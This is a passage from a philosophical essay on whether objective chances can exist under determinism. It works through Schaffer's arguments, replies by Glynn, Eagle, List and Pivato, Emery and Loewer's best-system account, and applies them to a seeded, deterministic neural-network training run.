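In a deterministic world, H and L entail the result of seed 17's run. That run learns A, so a reasonable person who takes H and L as given has a credence of 1 in A, and therefore Ch(A) = 1. For a seed whose run learns B, the same steps give Ch(A) = 0, so Ch(A) is not 0.3 for any seed.

The derivation from possibility uses the Realization Principle, according to which any event with a chance above 0 happens in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to now. If Ch(A) were 0.3, the chance of B would be 0.7, so there would have to be a world with our laws and our exact past, including the 17 in the configuration file, where this run learns B. Determinism rules out such a world, so the chance of B is 0 and Ch(A) is 1.

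The third connection is between chance and laws. Under the Lawful Magnitude Principle, if Ch(A) = x, then H and L together entail that Ch(A) = x. A chance must therefore follow from the laws and the facts so far, and can't depend on what anyone knows. Schaffer claims that deterministic laws never yield chances between 0 and 1, because together with H they entail the outcome itself. If that outcome is A, its chance can only be 1.

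In a footnote, Schaffer says he treats chance as depending only on the proposition, the world and the time. He says it is a separate question whether a "chance" relative to some further input would be compatible with determinism. Glynn thinks it is the same question, and his reply adds a further input.

### Jim, Jill and Tom

Glynn first disputes the claim that the laws of a deterministic world yield no chances. The fundamental laws yield none, but many laws of the special sciences, such as biology, economics and meteorology, are probabilistic. Mendel's laws of inheritance, for example, would still hold in a world whose particles all obeyed Newton's laws.

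In Glynn's example, two pea plants, Jim and Jill, each carry one round and one wrinkled version of a gene for pea shape, and one yellow and one green version of a gene for pea color. Round and yellow are dominant, so an offspring has wrinkled peas only if it inherits the wrinkled version from both parents. The probability of this is 1/4, and the same goes for green. The probability that their offspring, Tom, has round, green peas is therefore 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875. In experiments on 29,000 pea plants in all, Mendel found the corresponding ratio of 9:3:3:1 for crosses of two traits.

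Glynn argues that these are genuine laws because experiments confirm them, biologists use them to predict and explain, and they support claims about crosses that nobody made. They also seem to belong in what Lewis called the best system, the description of the world that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit. Physics alone gives no probability for round peas after such a cross, because countless arrangements of particles amount to one and the laws of physics leave open how common each arrangement is. A short extra rule that spreads probability over the arrangements supplies the missing probability, much as Barry Loewer had proposed for the starting conditions of the universe.

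Schaffer objects that a list of the exact initial conditions, added to deterministic laws, would entail every detail of history, and no probabilistic rule could be more informative. Glynn replies that Lewis wanted a system that specifies what happens, or with what chance, whenever a situation of a certain kind arises. A list of particle positions doesn't do that for kinds such as "cross between two such plants". It is also unclear how much the list would reduce the system's simplicity, since it could count as one added statement or as infinitely many.

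If Glynn is right about the laws, Mendel's laws give Tom a chance of 0.1875, and deterministic physics gives him a chance of 1 or 0. Glynn avoids the contradiction by assigning each chance to a level as well as a time. Philosophers already accept that chances vary with time. In an example of Lewis's, a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 has some chance of reaching the centre by noon. That chance rises and falls with the turns they take, and becomes 1 when they arrive at 11:49. These chances don't conflict, because they are chances at different times. In the same way, Glynn argues, 0.1875 is Tom's chance at the level of genetics, and 1 or 0 is his chance at the level of microphysics. The chance at each level is the one that level's laws entail, given the history. All three principles then need the same correction.

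| Principle | In Schaffer's argument | As Glynn revises it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal Principle, short form | Credence given the history and all the laws equals the chance | Credence given the history and the laws of one level equals the chance at that level |
| Realization Principle | An event with a positive chance happens in some world with the same history and the same laws | An event with a positive chance at one level happens in some world with the same history and the same laws of that level |
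| Lawful Magnitude Principle | The history and the laws entail the chance | The history and the laws of one level entail the chance at that level |

With these versions, Schaffer's derivations work only for chances at the fundamental level. If the researchers' 30% is a law of some higher level, seed 17's run can have a chance of 0.3 at that level and a chance of 1 in physics.

### Evidence that gives the answer away

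The change to the Principal Principle needs the most defence, because Lewis had counted the complete laws and history as admissible. Glynn, like Carl Hoefer before him, thinks this was a mistake. The complete laws and history contain a great deal of information about Tom's peas beyond the genetic chance of 0.1875, and in a deterministic world they even entail the outcome. They are therefore inadmissible relative to the genetic chance, and Lewis should not have substituted them for E. History combined with Mendel's laws alone is admissible, because it gives information about Tom's peas only by giving that chance.

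Glynn admits that his revised principle doesn't settle what someone who knows all the laws and the whole history should believe, because it doesn't rank the chances of different levels. He finds it plausible that in a deterministic world this person should follow the fundamental chance, which is 1 or 0. The chance of 0.1875 is therefore a guide only for people who lack some of this information or set some of it aside. Some philosophers conclude that it isn't a chance at all. Bradley's *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?* (2017) describes the view of Aidan Lyon, who insists that history and the laws are plainly admissible. Lyon accepts that probabilities like Tom's are objective, but he puts them in a separate category, which he calls counterfactual probabilities.

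Glynn's concession is more damaging for seed 17 than for Tom. Nobody will ever know the position of every particle in a pea flower, but the researchers have the program, the data, the machine and the number 17 before the run starts. They lack only the result of a calculation. The standard theory of credence makes no allowance for that, since it demands a credence of 1 in anything that one's evidence entails. By this standard, a researcher who knows that the seed is 17 should never have had a credence of 0.3 in A. Most people would find 0.3 sensible, but it is sensible in the same way as a credence of 0.1 that some distant digit of π is a 7, and few people would call that 0.1 a chance.

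Glynn also argues that a function with only 0s and 1s plays the role of chance badly. Causes usually raise the chances of their effects. If weight decay is one of the causes of A, we would expect:

Ch(A | weight decay) > Ch(A | no weight decay)

The conditional chance of A given B is usually defined as the chance of both divided by the chance of B. If all chances in a deterministic world are trivial (0 or 1), a team that will in fact use weight decay has a chance of 0 of leaving it out. Any chance conditional on leaving it out then involves dividing by zero, so it can't be compared with the chance conditional on using it. Yet the researchers made a comparison of this sort with recipes R and R′, measuring 30% against 5%. Glynn treats this argument as a supplement to his main case, and it relies on a definition of conditional chance that Alan Hájek has challenged. Schaffer's supporters could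 also say that the researchers compared frequencies in two groups of runs, and that this is enough to show that weight decay makes a difference.

### What a run can do

Under Glynn's version of the Realization Principle, an event is possible if the history and the laws of the relevant level leave it open. He appeals to the way people talk about chances. A meteorologist may give a hurricane a 35% chance of making landfall in southern Florida without any opinion on whether the fundamental laws leave both outcomes open, and doubts about those laws don't lead to doubts about the 35%.

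Glynn also imagines a world in which Tom is almost certain to have round, green peas, and only an extremely unlikely quantum event could prevent it. On Schaffer's principle, that remote possibility permits a genetic chance of 0.8125 that Tom's peas are not round and green. Without it, the chance would have to be 0, which Glynn finds absurd. Similarly, if a stray particle could flip a bit in a computer's memory and send seed 17's run towards B, Schaffer's principle would allow a 0.7 chance of B. With perfect shielding, it would not, even though shielding seems irrelevant to how often recipe R leads to B. But Schaffer can reply that B's chance was never 0.7, and that shielding makes a suitably tiny difference by reducing it from one in some enormous number to 0.

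Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, describes another way to keep chance connected with possibility, by holding fixed only the large-scale history of the world. Anyone who rejects deterministic chance then has to explain why the microscopic history should stay fixed too. Emery acknowledges that, oddly, this approach allows past microscopic events to have chances between 0 and 1.

Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance*, agrees with Schaffer that earlier accounts, including Glynn's, fail. But he thinks philosophers have neglected the link between chance and ability. It sounds contradictory to say that a coin can land heads but has no chance of landing heads. Eagle proposes, as a first approximation, that a thing has some chance of doing something exactly when it can do it. What a thing can do depends on what the speaker holds fixed. In an example that Bradley takes from Lewis, a person who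 never learned Finnish can speak it if we hold fixed only facts about their vocal cords, but not if we also hold fixed that they never learned it. Similarly, seed 17's run can learn B if we hold fixed only the recipe, but not if we also hold fixed the seed. The researchers and Schaffer could then both be right if they hold different facts fixed.

Eagle considers the objection that a dart with a point-sized tip could hit any point on a board, yet the probability of its hitting any particular point is 0. He replies that such darts are idealizations, but concedes that this doesn't settle the objection. The problem doesn't arise for seeds, because a program accepts only finitely many, so each is a positive share of the total. A more serious limitation for recipe R is that "can" has no degrees. Eagle's principle may allow both A and B some chance, but it doesn't explain why the chances should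 be 0.3 and 0.7.

Eagle's *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* later described the argument over possibility as a stalemate. Defenders of deterministic chance start from probabilities that scientists use successfully and infer that there must be some matching sense of "possible". Their opponents infer that these probabilities aren't chances, based on what the laws and the past allow. Each side can accept that chance requires possibility while rejecting the other's account of what is possible.

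### Whether the 30% belongs to a higher level

Glynn's reply lets the 30% count as a chance only if "recipe R yields A with probability 0.3" is a law at a level of description that doesn't include the seed.

The statement resembles a law in some ways. A thousand runs support it, it predicts about 30 A's in the next hundred runs with new seeds, and it applies to runs that nobody carries out. But it concerns a single recipe, and removing weight decay changes the figure. Similarly, the 0.1875 is not one of Mendel's laws but follows from them for a particular kind of cross. A science of training would need general laws from which the 30% followed for recipe R. The experiments with real networks provide hints of such regularities, such as the gradual rise in successful addition runs as networks got larger. They also provide reasons for caution, since weight decay's effect on the bracket rules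 changed with the number of layers. A more general candidate is the assumption that every seed is equally likely. Combined with the program, it gives 30%, but it is a law about how people or machines pick seeds, not about how networks learn.

The question of levels is harder. Glynn holds that two sciences describe different levels when different arrangements of what one studies can realize the same thing studied by the other. "Learned A" passes this test, since the 300 networks that learned A all have different weights. "Run of recipe R" passes too, since a run with any seed counts as one. But Glynn adds that a level can have chances between 0 and 1 only if its own laws are not deterministic. A training program in deterministic mode is deterministic at its own level, whether or not physics is. So if the seed belongs to the level at which researchers describe training, the 0.3 is not a chance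 at that level.

The seed does seem to belong in the description of the run. It is in the configuration file next to the learning rate, and is just as easy to read. Leaving it out seems to make the description less specific, like saying "a card" instead of "the seven of clubs", rather than move it to a higher level, like describing genes instead of particles. On that view, the recipe is an incomplete description of the run, and 30% is the share of complete descriptions that lead to A.

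The case for treating recipes as a level of their own would be stronger if researchers could explain things in terms of recipes and algorithms without mentioning seeds, as geneticists explain things without mentioning particles. To some extent they can, since weight decay helps explain the 30% and no particular seed does, but these explanations are not yet as general as Mendel's. Recipes' failure to explain single runs isn't a special problem for them, because genetics can't explain why Tom in particular has round, green peas either.

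### Chance from grouping states together

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, define levels without relying on the special sciences. For them, a higher level groups a system's detailed states and treats each group as a single state. A history is the sequence of states over time, and it is indeterministic if at some point its past has more than one possible continuation.

One of their examples starts with a number between 0 and 1 and applies the same rule repeatedly. The rule doubles any number that is at most one half. It doubles any larger number too, but then subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 1/7, the sequence is 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7 and so on, and each number fixes the next. If we record only whether each number is low (at most one half) or high, the sequence becomes low, low, high, high, low, high. Across all the possible starting numbers, every sequence of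 lows and highs occurs, so a record of any length can be followed by either a low or a high. The starting numbers that produce any particular sequence of four fill a sixteenth of the range, those for a sequence of five fill a thirty-second, and so on. It is therefore natural to give low and high the chances of a fair coin.

List and Pivato insist that a question about chance must stay on one level. In their view, it is a category mistake to ask for the high-level chance of "low" given that the number is exactly 1/7. This lets them keep Lewis's idea that all past history is admissible, as long as that history is described at the level in question. They can then apply Schaffer's requirements at the higher level and find that chances between 0 and 1 satisfy them.

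The toy generator from the start of the report behaves differently. If its numbers count as low below 8 and high otherwise, either can follow low, high, high, high, since 1, 8, 11, 10 leads to 5, while 5, 12, 15, 14 leads to 9. But no two stretches of five in its cycle have the same pattern, so a record of five entries has only one possible continuation. A real generator has far more states, but still a finite number, so a long enough record of its output will normally have only one possible continuation too. By List and Pivato's definition, the chances in a pseudo-random sequence therefore eventually all become 0 or 1. Their own example avoids this because its starting number, which lies between 0 and 1, can have infinitely many digits.

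A record of recipes and the algorithms that runs learned is better protected, because one entry per run reveals very little about the seed. Even so, the approach makes it easy for something to count as a chance. Any grouping of states defines a level, and List and Pivato accept that we may choose one entirely because of our own limitations. They also allow that more than one set of chances could fit the same level. They get their fair-coin chances from the symmetry of the example, and recipe R has no such symmetry between A and B.

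List and Pivato have a good answer to anyone who dismisses all these probabilities as ignorance. A gambler might put the probability of two ones at 1/36 both for a throw she is about to make and for one that has already landed behind a screen. A complete record of events so far, at the level of dice and tables, would reveal the result behind the screen but leave the next throw open. List and Pivato count a probability as purely epistemic if such a record would turn it into 0 or 1. By this test, if seed 17's run has finished but nobody has inspected the network, a colleague's probability of 0.3 reflects only ignorance.

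### What the 30% is needed for

Schaffer calls useful probabilities in deterministic worlds "epistemic chances", and he accepts that they can have scientific credentials. If both sides think the 30% is informative and well supported, they may only be arguing about a word, a possibility Bradley raises. Bradley adds that anyone who reserves "chance" for the fundamental level needs to show that such a level exists.

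Emery's argument could give the dispute some substance. Emery calls a probability objective only if it doesn't depend on our evidence, our nature or the way we reason. A rational degree of belief can guide predictions, so being useful for prediction doesn't make a probability objective. But physicists also use probabilities to explain. They explain why a gas never gathers in one corner of its box by saying that this is possible but extremely unlikely. Our knowledge of the gas can't be why it stays spread out. Emery concludes that if the probability explains this behaviour, it must be objective, and so there are chances even where the fundamental laws are deterministic.

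The obvious objection is that the exact starting positions of the particles, together with the laws, already explain what the gas does. Emery answers that physicists routinely give probabilistic explanations, and that philosophers should accept them unless they have a strong reason not to. Peter Railton, however, allows such explanations only for processes that are really indeterministic.

For recipe R, we want to explain why 300 of 1,000 runs learned A. A list of the 1,000 seeds, combined with the program, entails that number exactly, but it doesn't explain why another 1,000 seeds would give nearly the same result. We could explain that by saying that each run had a 0.3 chance of learning A. We could also explain it by saying that about 30% of all the seeds the program accepts lead to A, and that the researchers' seeds were a fair sample. The share among all seeds is objective in Emery's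 sense, because it depends only on the program and the machine, and the explanation isn't circular, because that share is a different fact from the count of 300. Emery's argument therefore supports the claim that something objective explains the 30% rate, but it doesn't show that seed 17's run, taken by itself, had a 0.3 chance of learning A.

Emery, in *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism*, considers the argument from explanation especially promising but notes that few have developed it in detail. It may also require more of chances than its supporters want, since most of them think that chances merely summarize the pattern of actual events, and it is hard to see how a summary could explain that pattern. Dmitri Gallow has since defended deterministic chances that combine a system's dynamics with reasonable starting credences. He argues that they obey a version of the Principal Principle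 and can explain long-run frequencies. By Emery's strict standard, though, the use of reasonable credences would count against calling them chances.

### Running seed 17 again

On Monday the researchers run recipe R with seed 17 for the first time, and the run learns A. On Tuesday they run R with seed 17 again, on the same machine and in deterministic mode. What is the chance that Tuesday's run learns A?

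Anyone who knows Monday's result should have a credence of 1 that Tuesday's run will repeat it. With an ordinary coin, Monday's toss would make no difference to someone who already knew the chance of heads. Here, learning Monday's result raises a person's credence from 0.3 to 1. So if Tuesday's chance is still 0.3, Monday's result must be inadmissible evidence, which would be a strange way to classify an entry in last night's log. Glynn excluded the complete laws of physics as inadmissible, but nobody knows those laws. The researchers only need to know that runs with the same seed repeat, which requires no knowledge of physics or the network's weights.

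"Runs with the same seed repeat" is arguably also a law at the researchers' level. It is at least as well supported as the 30%, and it covers every recipe they run in deterministic mode. Together with Monday's result, it entails that Tuesday's run will learn A, so the chance that Tuesday's run learns A is 1 on Glynn's own version of the Lawful Magnitude Principle. List and Pivato could avoid this result by choosing a level whose descriptions leave out seeds, but then Tuesday's run could not be described at that level as a repeat of Monday's.

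Perhaps the chance was 0.3 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, with no incoherence. Before Monday, one could assign a chance of 0.3 that every run of seed 17 learns A and 0.7 that every run learns B. Monday's result then rules out the second possibility, just as reaching the centre of the labyrinth at 11:49 makes the chance of getting there by noon 1.

However, the two runs are the same process. On Bradley's account of the link between chance and intrinsic features, repeating an experiment should leave the chances the same. Not everyone accepts this requirement, and Bradley stresses that it applies only when the whole set-up is duplicated. Gravity affects a weighted coin's chances, so a copy of the coin on the Moon may have different chances. But Tuesday's set-up duplicates everything that affected Monday's run, down to the last bit.

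The problem gets worse if a second team had run seed 17 on Sunday, on an identical machine in another city. By the same reasoning, Monday's chance would already have been 1, even though nobody on the first team knew it and their machine was no different. A probability that depends on whether someone elsewhere has already done the same calculation looks like a measure of available evidence rather than a property of Monday's run.

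Eagle's later paper proposes that if an event has some chance of happening, it can't already be settled that it won't. Eagle leaves open whether determinism makes everything settled in advance. He thinks defenders of deterministic chance have principled ways to deny that it does, though these may require larger concessions than they make elsewhere. With a coin, they can plausibly say that the matter is open until the coin lands, since nobody can toss it again in exactly the same way to check. This is much harder to say about seed 17, because Sunday's run would only reveal that the seed leads to A, which the recipe, seed, software and machine had already settled.

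Chance could still enter through the choice of seed. Before the researchers choose, there may be a 0.3 chance that their next run will use a seed that leads to A. Once they have chosen 17, the chance is 1, and it stays at 1 however often they run it. Monday and Tuesday no longer conflict, because the researchers chose the seed on Monday and only reused it on Tuesday. But this works only if the choice of seed is a matter of chance, and often it doesn't seem to be. Researchers who work through the seeds from 1 to 1,000 know in advance that they will use 17 right after 16.

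## Loewer's account: chance as a distribution over starting conditions

If chance enters a seeded run only through the choice of seed, all of the chance is in how the run starts. The philosopher Barry Loewer has proposed a similar account of the universe, in which the laws of physics may be deterministic and all of the chance is in the starting conditions.

### The melting ice cube

Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, considers an ice cube in a glass of warm water. The macrostate of the glass is its description in large-scale terms such as temperature and volume. Its microstate is the exact position and momentum of every particle. A vast number of microstates fit any one macrostate, and Newton's laws determine what happens from each. Nearly all of them lead to the ice melting. But Newton's laws also allow every motion to run in reverse, so some lead to the ice cube growing while the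 water gets warmer.

Nobody has seen an ice cube grow this way. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat from the motions of particles, explains why in terms of probability. Microstates that make the ice grow are overwhelmingly improbable. But each glass has just one microstate, which already determines whether its ice will melt. Someone who knew that microstate and could do the calculation would not need the probability, so it seems to measure only everyone else's ignorance.

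Loewer gives two reasons why the probabilities can't just measure our ignorance. First, our ignorance has no effect on the ice, so it can't explain why the ice melts. Second, "ice cubes in warm water melt" is a law, though not a fundamental one. Observations confirm it, and it holds even for ice cubes that nobody ever puts in water. Newton's laws permit the reverse, so physicists can derive this law only by adding the probabilities, and our beliefs surely don't determine what the laws of nature are. Yet determinism seems to leave probabilities nothing to measure except ignorance. Loewer calls this conflict the paradox of deterministic probabilities.

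Popper thought that the success of statistical mechanics showed the underlying laws to be indeterministic. Loewer replies that ice would melt just as reliably under deterministic laws with suitable starting conditions. Quantum mechanics doesn't remove the problem of reconciling chance with deterministic laws, because some versions of it are deterministic. The nature of the probabilities in statistical mechanics is still an open question. Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, call it puzzling because the probabilities seem to vanish for anyone who knows the exact microstate, yet they accurately describe everything from steam engines to stars.

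### Eight conditions

Loewer lists eight conditions that an account of chance should meet. Chance should guide belief, exist independently of what anyone thinks, and help explain events. Scientists should be able to learn about it by ordinary statistical methods. It should sometimes apply to single events, and it should be closely connected with frequencies without having to equal them. The last two conditions, which come from theories like statistical mechanics, are that a probability distribution over the universe's starting conditions should make sense and that chances between 0 and 1 should be compatible with determinism. Schaffer would reject the last condition, so the list can't refute him, but it can show which accounts are available to someone who accepts that condition. Loewer thinks most of the familiar ones fail.

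| Account | What a probability is | Why Loewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | The strength of a situation's tendency to produce an outcome | Under a deterministic law, the tendency to produce the actual outcome always has strength 1 |
| Personal belief | Someone's credence | Nobody's credence explains melting or makes a generalization a law |
| Indifference | The credence that logic recommends to someone with no relevant information, with equal shares for all possibilities | There are many ways to assign equal shares to a continuum of microstates, and the result ignores the actual one |
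| Actual frequency | The share of cases in all of history | The universe starts only once, and chances can differ from frequencies |
| Hypothetical frequency | The share in an endless series of repetitions | Even an endless series could give a share that differs from the chance |
| Time average | The share of time a system spends in a state over the infinitely long run | Most systems either can't be shown to behave in the required way or can be shown not to, and a long-run average needn't tell us what we will find now |

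The indifference principle comes closest to what physicists do, since they give equal weight to equal volumes of microstates. Loewer's main complaint is that it would give the same probabilities in any world, whereas objective chances should have some connection with what actually happens. If ice cubes in warm water had always grown, the principle would still make melting overwhelmingly probable.

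### A short description of a long history

Loewer finds this connection in Lewis's idea of the best system. On Lewis's view, the laws of nature are the general truths in the description of the universe that best combines brevity and informativeness. Marc Lange illustrates this with an imaginary conversation, which Dorst retells in *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?* You ask God to describe the universe, and God begins to list the state of every particle at every time. You have an appointment in a few minutes, so God gives you the brief, informative description instead.

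We get chances by allowing some of the statements in the description to be about probabilities. Imagine a world whose whole history is 1,000 coin tosses, 503 of which land heads in no apparent order. A complete list of the results is perfectly informative but takes 1,000 letters. One sentence can replace it: "The tosses are independent, and each has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads." We can't learn from this sentence which tosses landed heads, but we can learn that about half of them did, that the same is true of any long stretch chosen in advance, and that about one in eight sets of three tosses is all heads.

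A probabilistic statement can't be true or false of the results in the simple way that a list is, so Lewis proposed another test, fit, which is the probability that a system assigns to the actual history. The sentence about the coin gives the actual sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹, but other short descriptions may fit worse. With a probability of 0.6 for heads, the actual sequence would be about 200 million times less probable. A probability of 0.503 would improve the fit by about 2%, but would require a more complicated number. One half is therefore a good candidate for the chance of heads, even though the frequency is slightly higher.

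If the coin had instead alternated between heads and tails, the best summary of the tosses would not have given heads a probability of one half. The sentence "heads and tails alternate, starting with heads" is just as short and gives that sequence a probability of 1. The best summary uses a probability only where no short exact description exists.

This account also gives a reason for letting chances guide credence. In *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (2004), Loewer treats fit as a kind of information. A high probability for a true statement is informative only to someone who responds to it with a high credence. The Principal Principle is therefore built into how we compare systems, because we judge them by the credences they recommend. Someone who followed the opposite rule, setting their credence in heads to 1 minus the stated probability, would choose a system with the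 probabilities reversed and end up with the same credences as everyone else.

### Adding probabilities at the beginning

Lewis thought that every chance had to come from a law of the form "if history has gone this way so far, the chance of that outcome is x". In a deterministic world, such laws yield only 0 and 1. Loewer's own step is to drop this requirement and let a system contain a probability distribution over starting conditions. Following the philosopher David Albert, he proposes a package of three statements:

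1. Particles obey Newton's laws.
2. The universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy.
3. All microstates that fit this macrostate were equally probable, in the sense that equal volumes of them have equal probability.

The entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates fit it, so "very low entropy" means that comparatively few do. Philosophers call the second statement the Past Hypothesis. Dorst explains that without it, the probabilities would work the same way in both directions of time. We could correctly predict that a half-melted ice cube will be more melted in a few minutes, but we would also have to conclude that it was probably more melted a few minutes ago.

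The second and third statements add little length to Newton's laws. If Albert and Loewer are right, adding them is enough to derive the melting of ice, the spreading of gases and the rest of thermodynamics. The combination is therefore a strong candidate for the best system, which would make its probabilities part of the best description of the world, whatever anyone believes about them. These probabilities don't conflict with determinism because they concern which microstate the universe started in, and each microstate has only one possible future.

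To find the chance of an ordinary event, we take the starting distribution, discard every microstate that conflicts with the macroscopic facts, and keep the relative weights of the rest. A thermometer reading from the glass rules out many microstates, but the ice still melts from nearly all of those that remain. In *Is the Mentaculus the Best System of Our World?*, Hemmo and Shenker quote a later paper in which Loewer claims that the package gives the objective probability of any physical statement given any other. His examples are an ice cube melting within five minutes and President Trump being impeached.

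### Whether a starting distribution can be a law

Many people would expect a law to describe how things develop, not how they began. Loewer admits that a pattern in the starting conditions seems to need an explanation rather than provide one. According to Dorst, Lewis himself suggested that starting conditions might belong to the best system without being laws. Loewer's defenders reply that statements about starting conditions behave like laws, because they support claims about what would have happened if things had been different and help explain other laws.

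An example from Loewer's 2004 paper strengthens this reply. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, signals can't be sent faster than light, but this depends on the probability distribution over the particles' starting positions. Other distributions would allow such signals. If the distribution isn't a law, it is hard to see how the impossibility of these signals could be one.

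It is harder to see how the best system can explain the events it summarizes, which is the difficulty that Emery's argument from explanation faces. Loewer mostly defends his account by attacking the alternative, on which laws and chances govern events and make them happen. He finds it unclear how a law could do this, and even less clear why anyone should base their beliefs on governing chances. He admits that the governing view fits some intuitions better, such as the thought that two different sets of chances could have produced the same history. Even if his attack succeeds, it doesn't show how a summary can explain. Perhaps we can explain one ice cube's melting by placing it in the larger pattern, because it is such a small part of history that the summary hardly depends on it. We can't explain the whole pattern that way.

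Treating chances as part of a summary of the world's events also causes a technical problem. Suppose a world contains 1,000 coin tosses, half of which land heads, and the first 500 are evenly split. The best system then gives a chance of (1/2)⁵⁰⁰ that the other 500 will all land heads. But if they did, three quarters of all the tosses would be heads, and a different system would be best. The system therefore gives a positive chance to a future in which it would not be the best system. Lewis responded by slightly changing the Principal Principle, so that credence given a theory of chance equals the chance conditional on that theory. In ordinary cases, the two versions give almost the same results.

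### Many small systems instead of one universe

Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The Best Humean System for Statistical Mechanics*, accept the best-system approach but object to a distribution over the start of the universe. They argue that the universe started only once, so there is no collection of starts to summarize. They also argue that a distribution with a sharp peak at the actual starting microstate would be just as simple as a flat one and would fit history much better, so the flat distribution would not be part of the best system.

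This second argument seems too quick, because putting the peak in the right place would require describing the universe's starting microstate in enormous detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance and Initial Conditions* notes that a perfect specification of the starting condition would be more accurate than Albert and Loewer's package but much more complex.

Frigg and Hoefer base their own probabilities on ordinary systems such as gases in containers. The starting microstate of every such gas in history can be represented as a point in a space of possible microstates, and a smooth distribution briefly summarizes where these points lie. If the points are spread fairly evenly, a flat distribution fits them well and a sharply peaked one fits badly. The chance that a gas will behave normally is then a smoothed frequency across many real gases.

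Frigg and Hoefer also add a kind of simplicity that Loewer doesn't use. A system has "derivation-simplicity" if creatures like us can easily work out its consequences. Deterministic laws and exact microstates would entail the outcome of every coin toss, but only a superhuman intelligence could do the calculation. Adding the rule "heads has a probability of 1/2" makes the system one sentence longer but far easier to use. They think this justifies including the rule alongside deterministic laws and counting its probability as a chance at its own level.

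Dorst goes further in this practical direction and argues that the best system is the one that most helps people infer what they don't know from what they do. Everyone already knows that the past differed from the future, so Dorst drops the Past Hypothesis but keeps the flat distribution, applying it to the microstates compatible with a system's macrostate at whatever time we choose. Hemmo and Shenker object to Loewer's system for a different reason. They claim to derive both the Past Hypothesis and the flat distribution from the laws of motion and the macroscopic facts, which would leave a simpler system.

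Loewer, Frigg and Hoefer, and Dorst all hold the macroscopic facts fixed and spread probability over the microstates compatible with those facts. They disagree about which systems and times the distribution should cover.

### Seed 17 as a starting condition

These philosophers write about physics, but we can try the same procedure on recipe R. The seed looks well suited to the role of the microstate because, with the recipe and machine fixed, it determines everything that follows, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether the run will learn A or B. A program that stores its seed in 32 bits accepts 4,294,967,296 seeds. If 30% of them lead to A, that is about 1.29 billion seeds. Because the number of seeds is finite, "equal weight for each" has an obvious meaning, which it lacks for a continuum of microstates.

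Let M be the macroscopic facts at some moment, and let a(s) be 1 if seed s leads to A and 0 if it leads to B. Ignoring hardware faults for now, the chance of A is:

Ch(A | M) = the sum, over all seeds s, of Ch(s | M) × a(s)

This separates two things that the figure of 30% combines. The values of a(s) depend on the program and the machine, and they stay the same whatever seeds people use. The weights Ch(s | M) depend on how a seed gets into the program. If M gives every seed the same weight, the chance of A is 0.3.

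Nobody picks the microstate of an ice cube, but people do pick seeds, and not evenly. Suppose that half of all runs of R use a default seed of 1234, which leads to B, and the other half use seeds spread evenly over the whole range. If M doesn't reveal which kind of run this is, the chance of A is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. The program hasn't changed, only people's habits. (For some processes, the way people choose the starting condition makes almost no difference to the result.)

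The configuration file matters more because it contains the seed. No macroscopic description of a glass of water reveals its microstate, and we can't measure the microstate with ordinary instruments. But the seed is stored as text that can stay on a disk for years, and anyone with access to the file can read it. On any reasonable definition, the seed's value is a macroscopic fact, so it belongs in M.

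Learning one digit of the seed is like taking the temperature of the water. If we know only that the seed ends in 7, about 430 million seeds remain, and about 30% of these should still lead to A, since neighbouring seeds have nothing relevant in common. If we read the whole seed, only one remains, and the sum above reduces to a(17), which is 1. For a seed that leads to B, it would be 0. The actual chance is only near 1 or 0, because in a few microstates of the computer a stray particle flips a bit or the power fails, and the run produces something else.

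### Why the best system would just state the seed

Comparing the competing systems gives the same result. A glass of water contains more than 10²⁴ molecules, and specifying its microstate takes six numbers for the position and momentum of each. A distribution over microstates wins because the exact description is far too long. For our run, the exact description is "seed 17", which is shorter than any sentence about a distribution over four billion seeds and, together with the program, fixes the final network. Frigg and Hoefer's argument about a peaked distribution seemed too quick when applied to the universe, but it works well here because two digits are enough to specify where the peak should be.

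An exact list of seeds can be short even for a thousand runs, as with "seeds 1 to 1,000". But if the seeds came from a clock or from coin tosses, an exact list would need a separate entry for every run, and a probability distribution would be a much shorter summary. The best system would then include chances for seeds, for the same reason that it includes chances for coins.

Derivation-simplicity offers another reason to count the 30% as a chance. The only known way to derive seed 17's result is to carry out the training, whereas anyone can use "about 30% of runs learn A" without a computer. But the strength of this reason depends on how we measure this kind of simplicity. Frigg and Hoefer suggest Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A training program can be short and still take weeks to run, so by that measure the exact derivation is already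 simple, and using the 30% instead gains little simplicity. A measure that counted computing time would suit their purpose better. Even that measure would show only that the 30% is a good rule for runs whose seeds we leave unstated, not that a run with 17 in its configuration file still has a chance of 0.3.

### Before and after the draw

The chance of A therefore changes when the seed enters the macroscopic record. Suppose seed 17 leads to A and seed 18 leads to B.

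| Moment | What the macroscopic facts settle | Chance that the run learns A |
|---|---|---|
| The program is about to read a seed from the last digits of a very precise clock | The recipe, but not the seed | About 0.3 |
| The clock has given 17, and the program has saved it | The recipe and the seed | Near 1 |
| The clock has given 18, and the program has saved it | The recipe and the seed | Near 0 |
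| A script is working through seeds 1 to 1,000 and has just finished 16 | The recipe and the next seed | Near 1 |

The change in the first three rows fits the picture of time that *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis* attributes to Loewer, in which macroscopic history is like a tree that branches towards the future. Given the present, several macroscopic futures have a substantial probability, while the actual macroscopic past has a probability near 1, and local records preserve much of it. Before the program reads the clock, there is a branch for each seed. Afterwards, only one branch is left, and the saved seed records which one. The last row involves no draw, so the chance was near 1 as soon as someone wrote the script, before any of the thousand runs had started.

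On this view, the chance of A was already near 1 on Monday morning, before the team's first run with seed 17, but nobody on the team knew it. If a bag contains three two-headed coins and seven two-tailed ones, the chance that your toss will land heads is 0.3 before you draw a coin. Once a coin is in your closed hand, the chance is 1 or 0, but your credence should still be 0.3, because you think it 30% likely that the chance is 1. A researcher who has chosen a seed but not yet trained the network is in much the same position, and their 0.3 is a sensible credence about an unknown chance. Unlike you, though, the researcher has already seen the seed and lacks only the result of the calculation.

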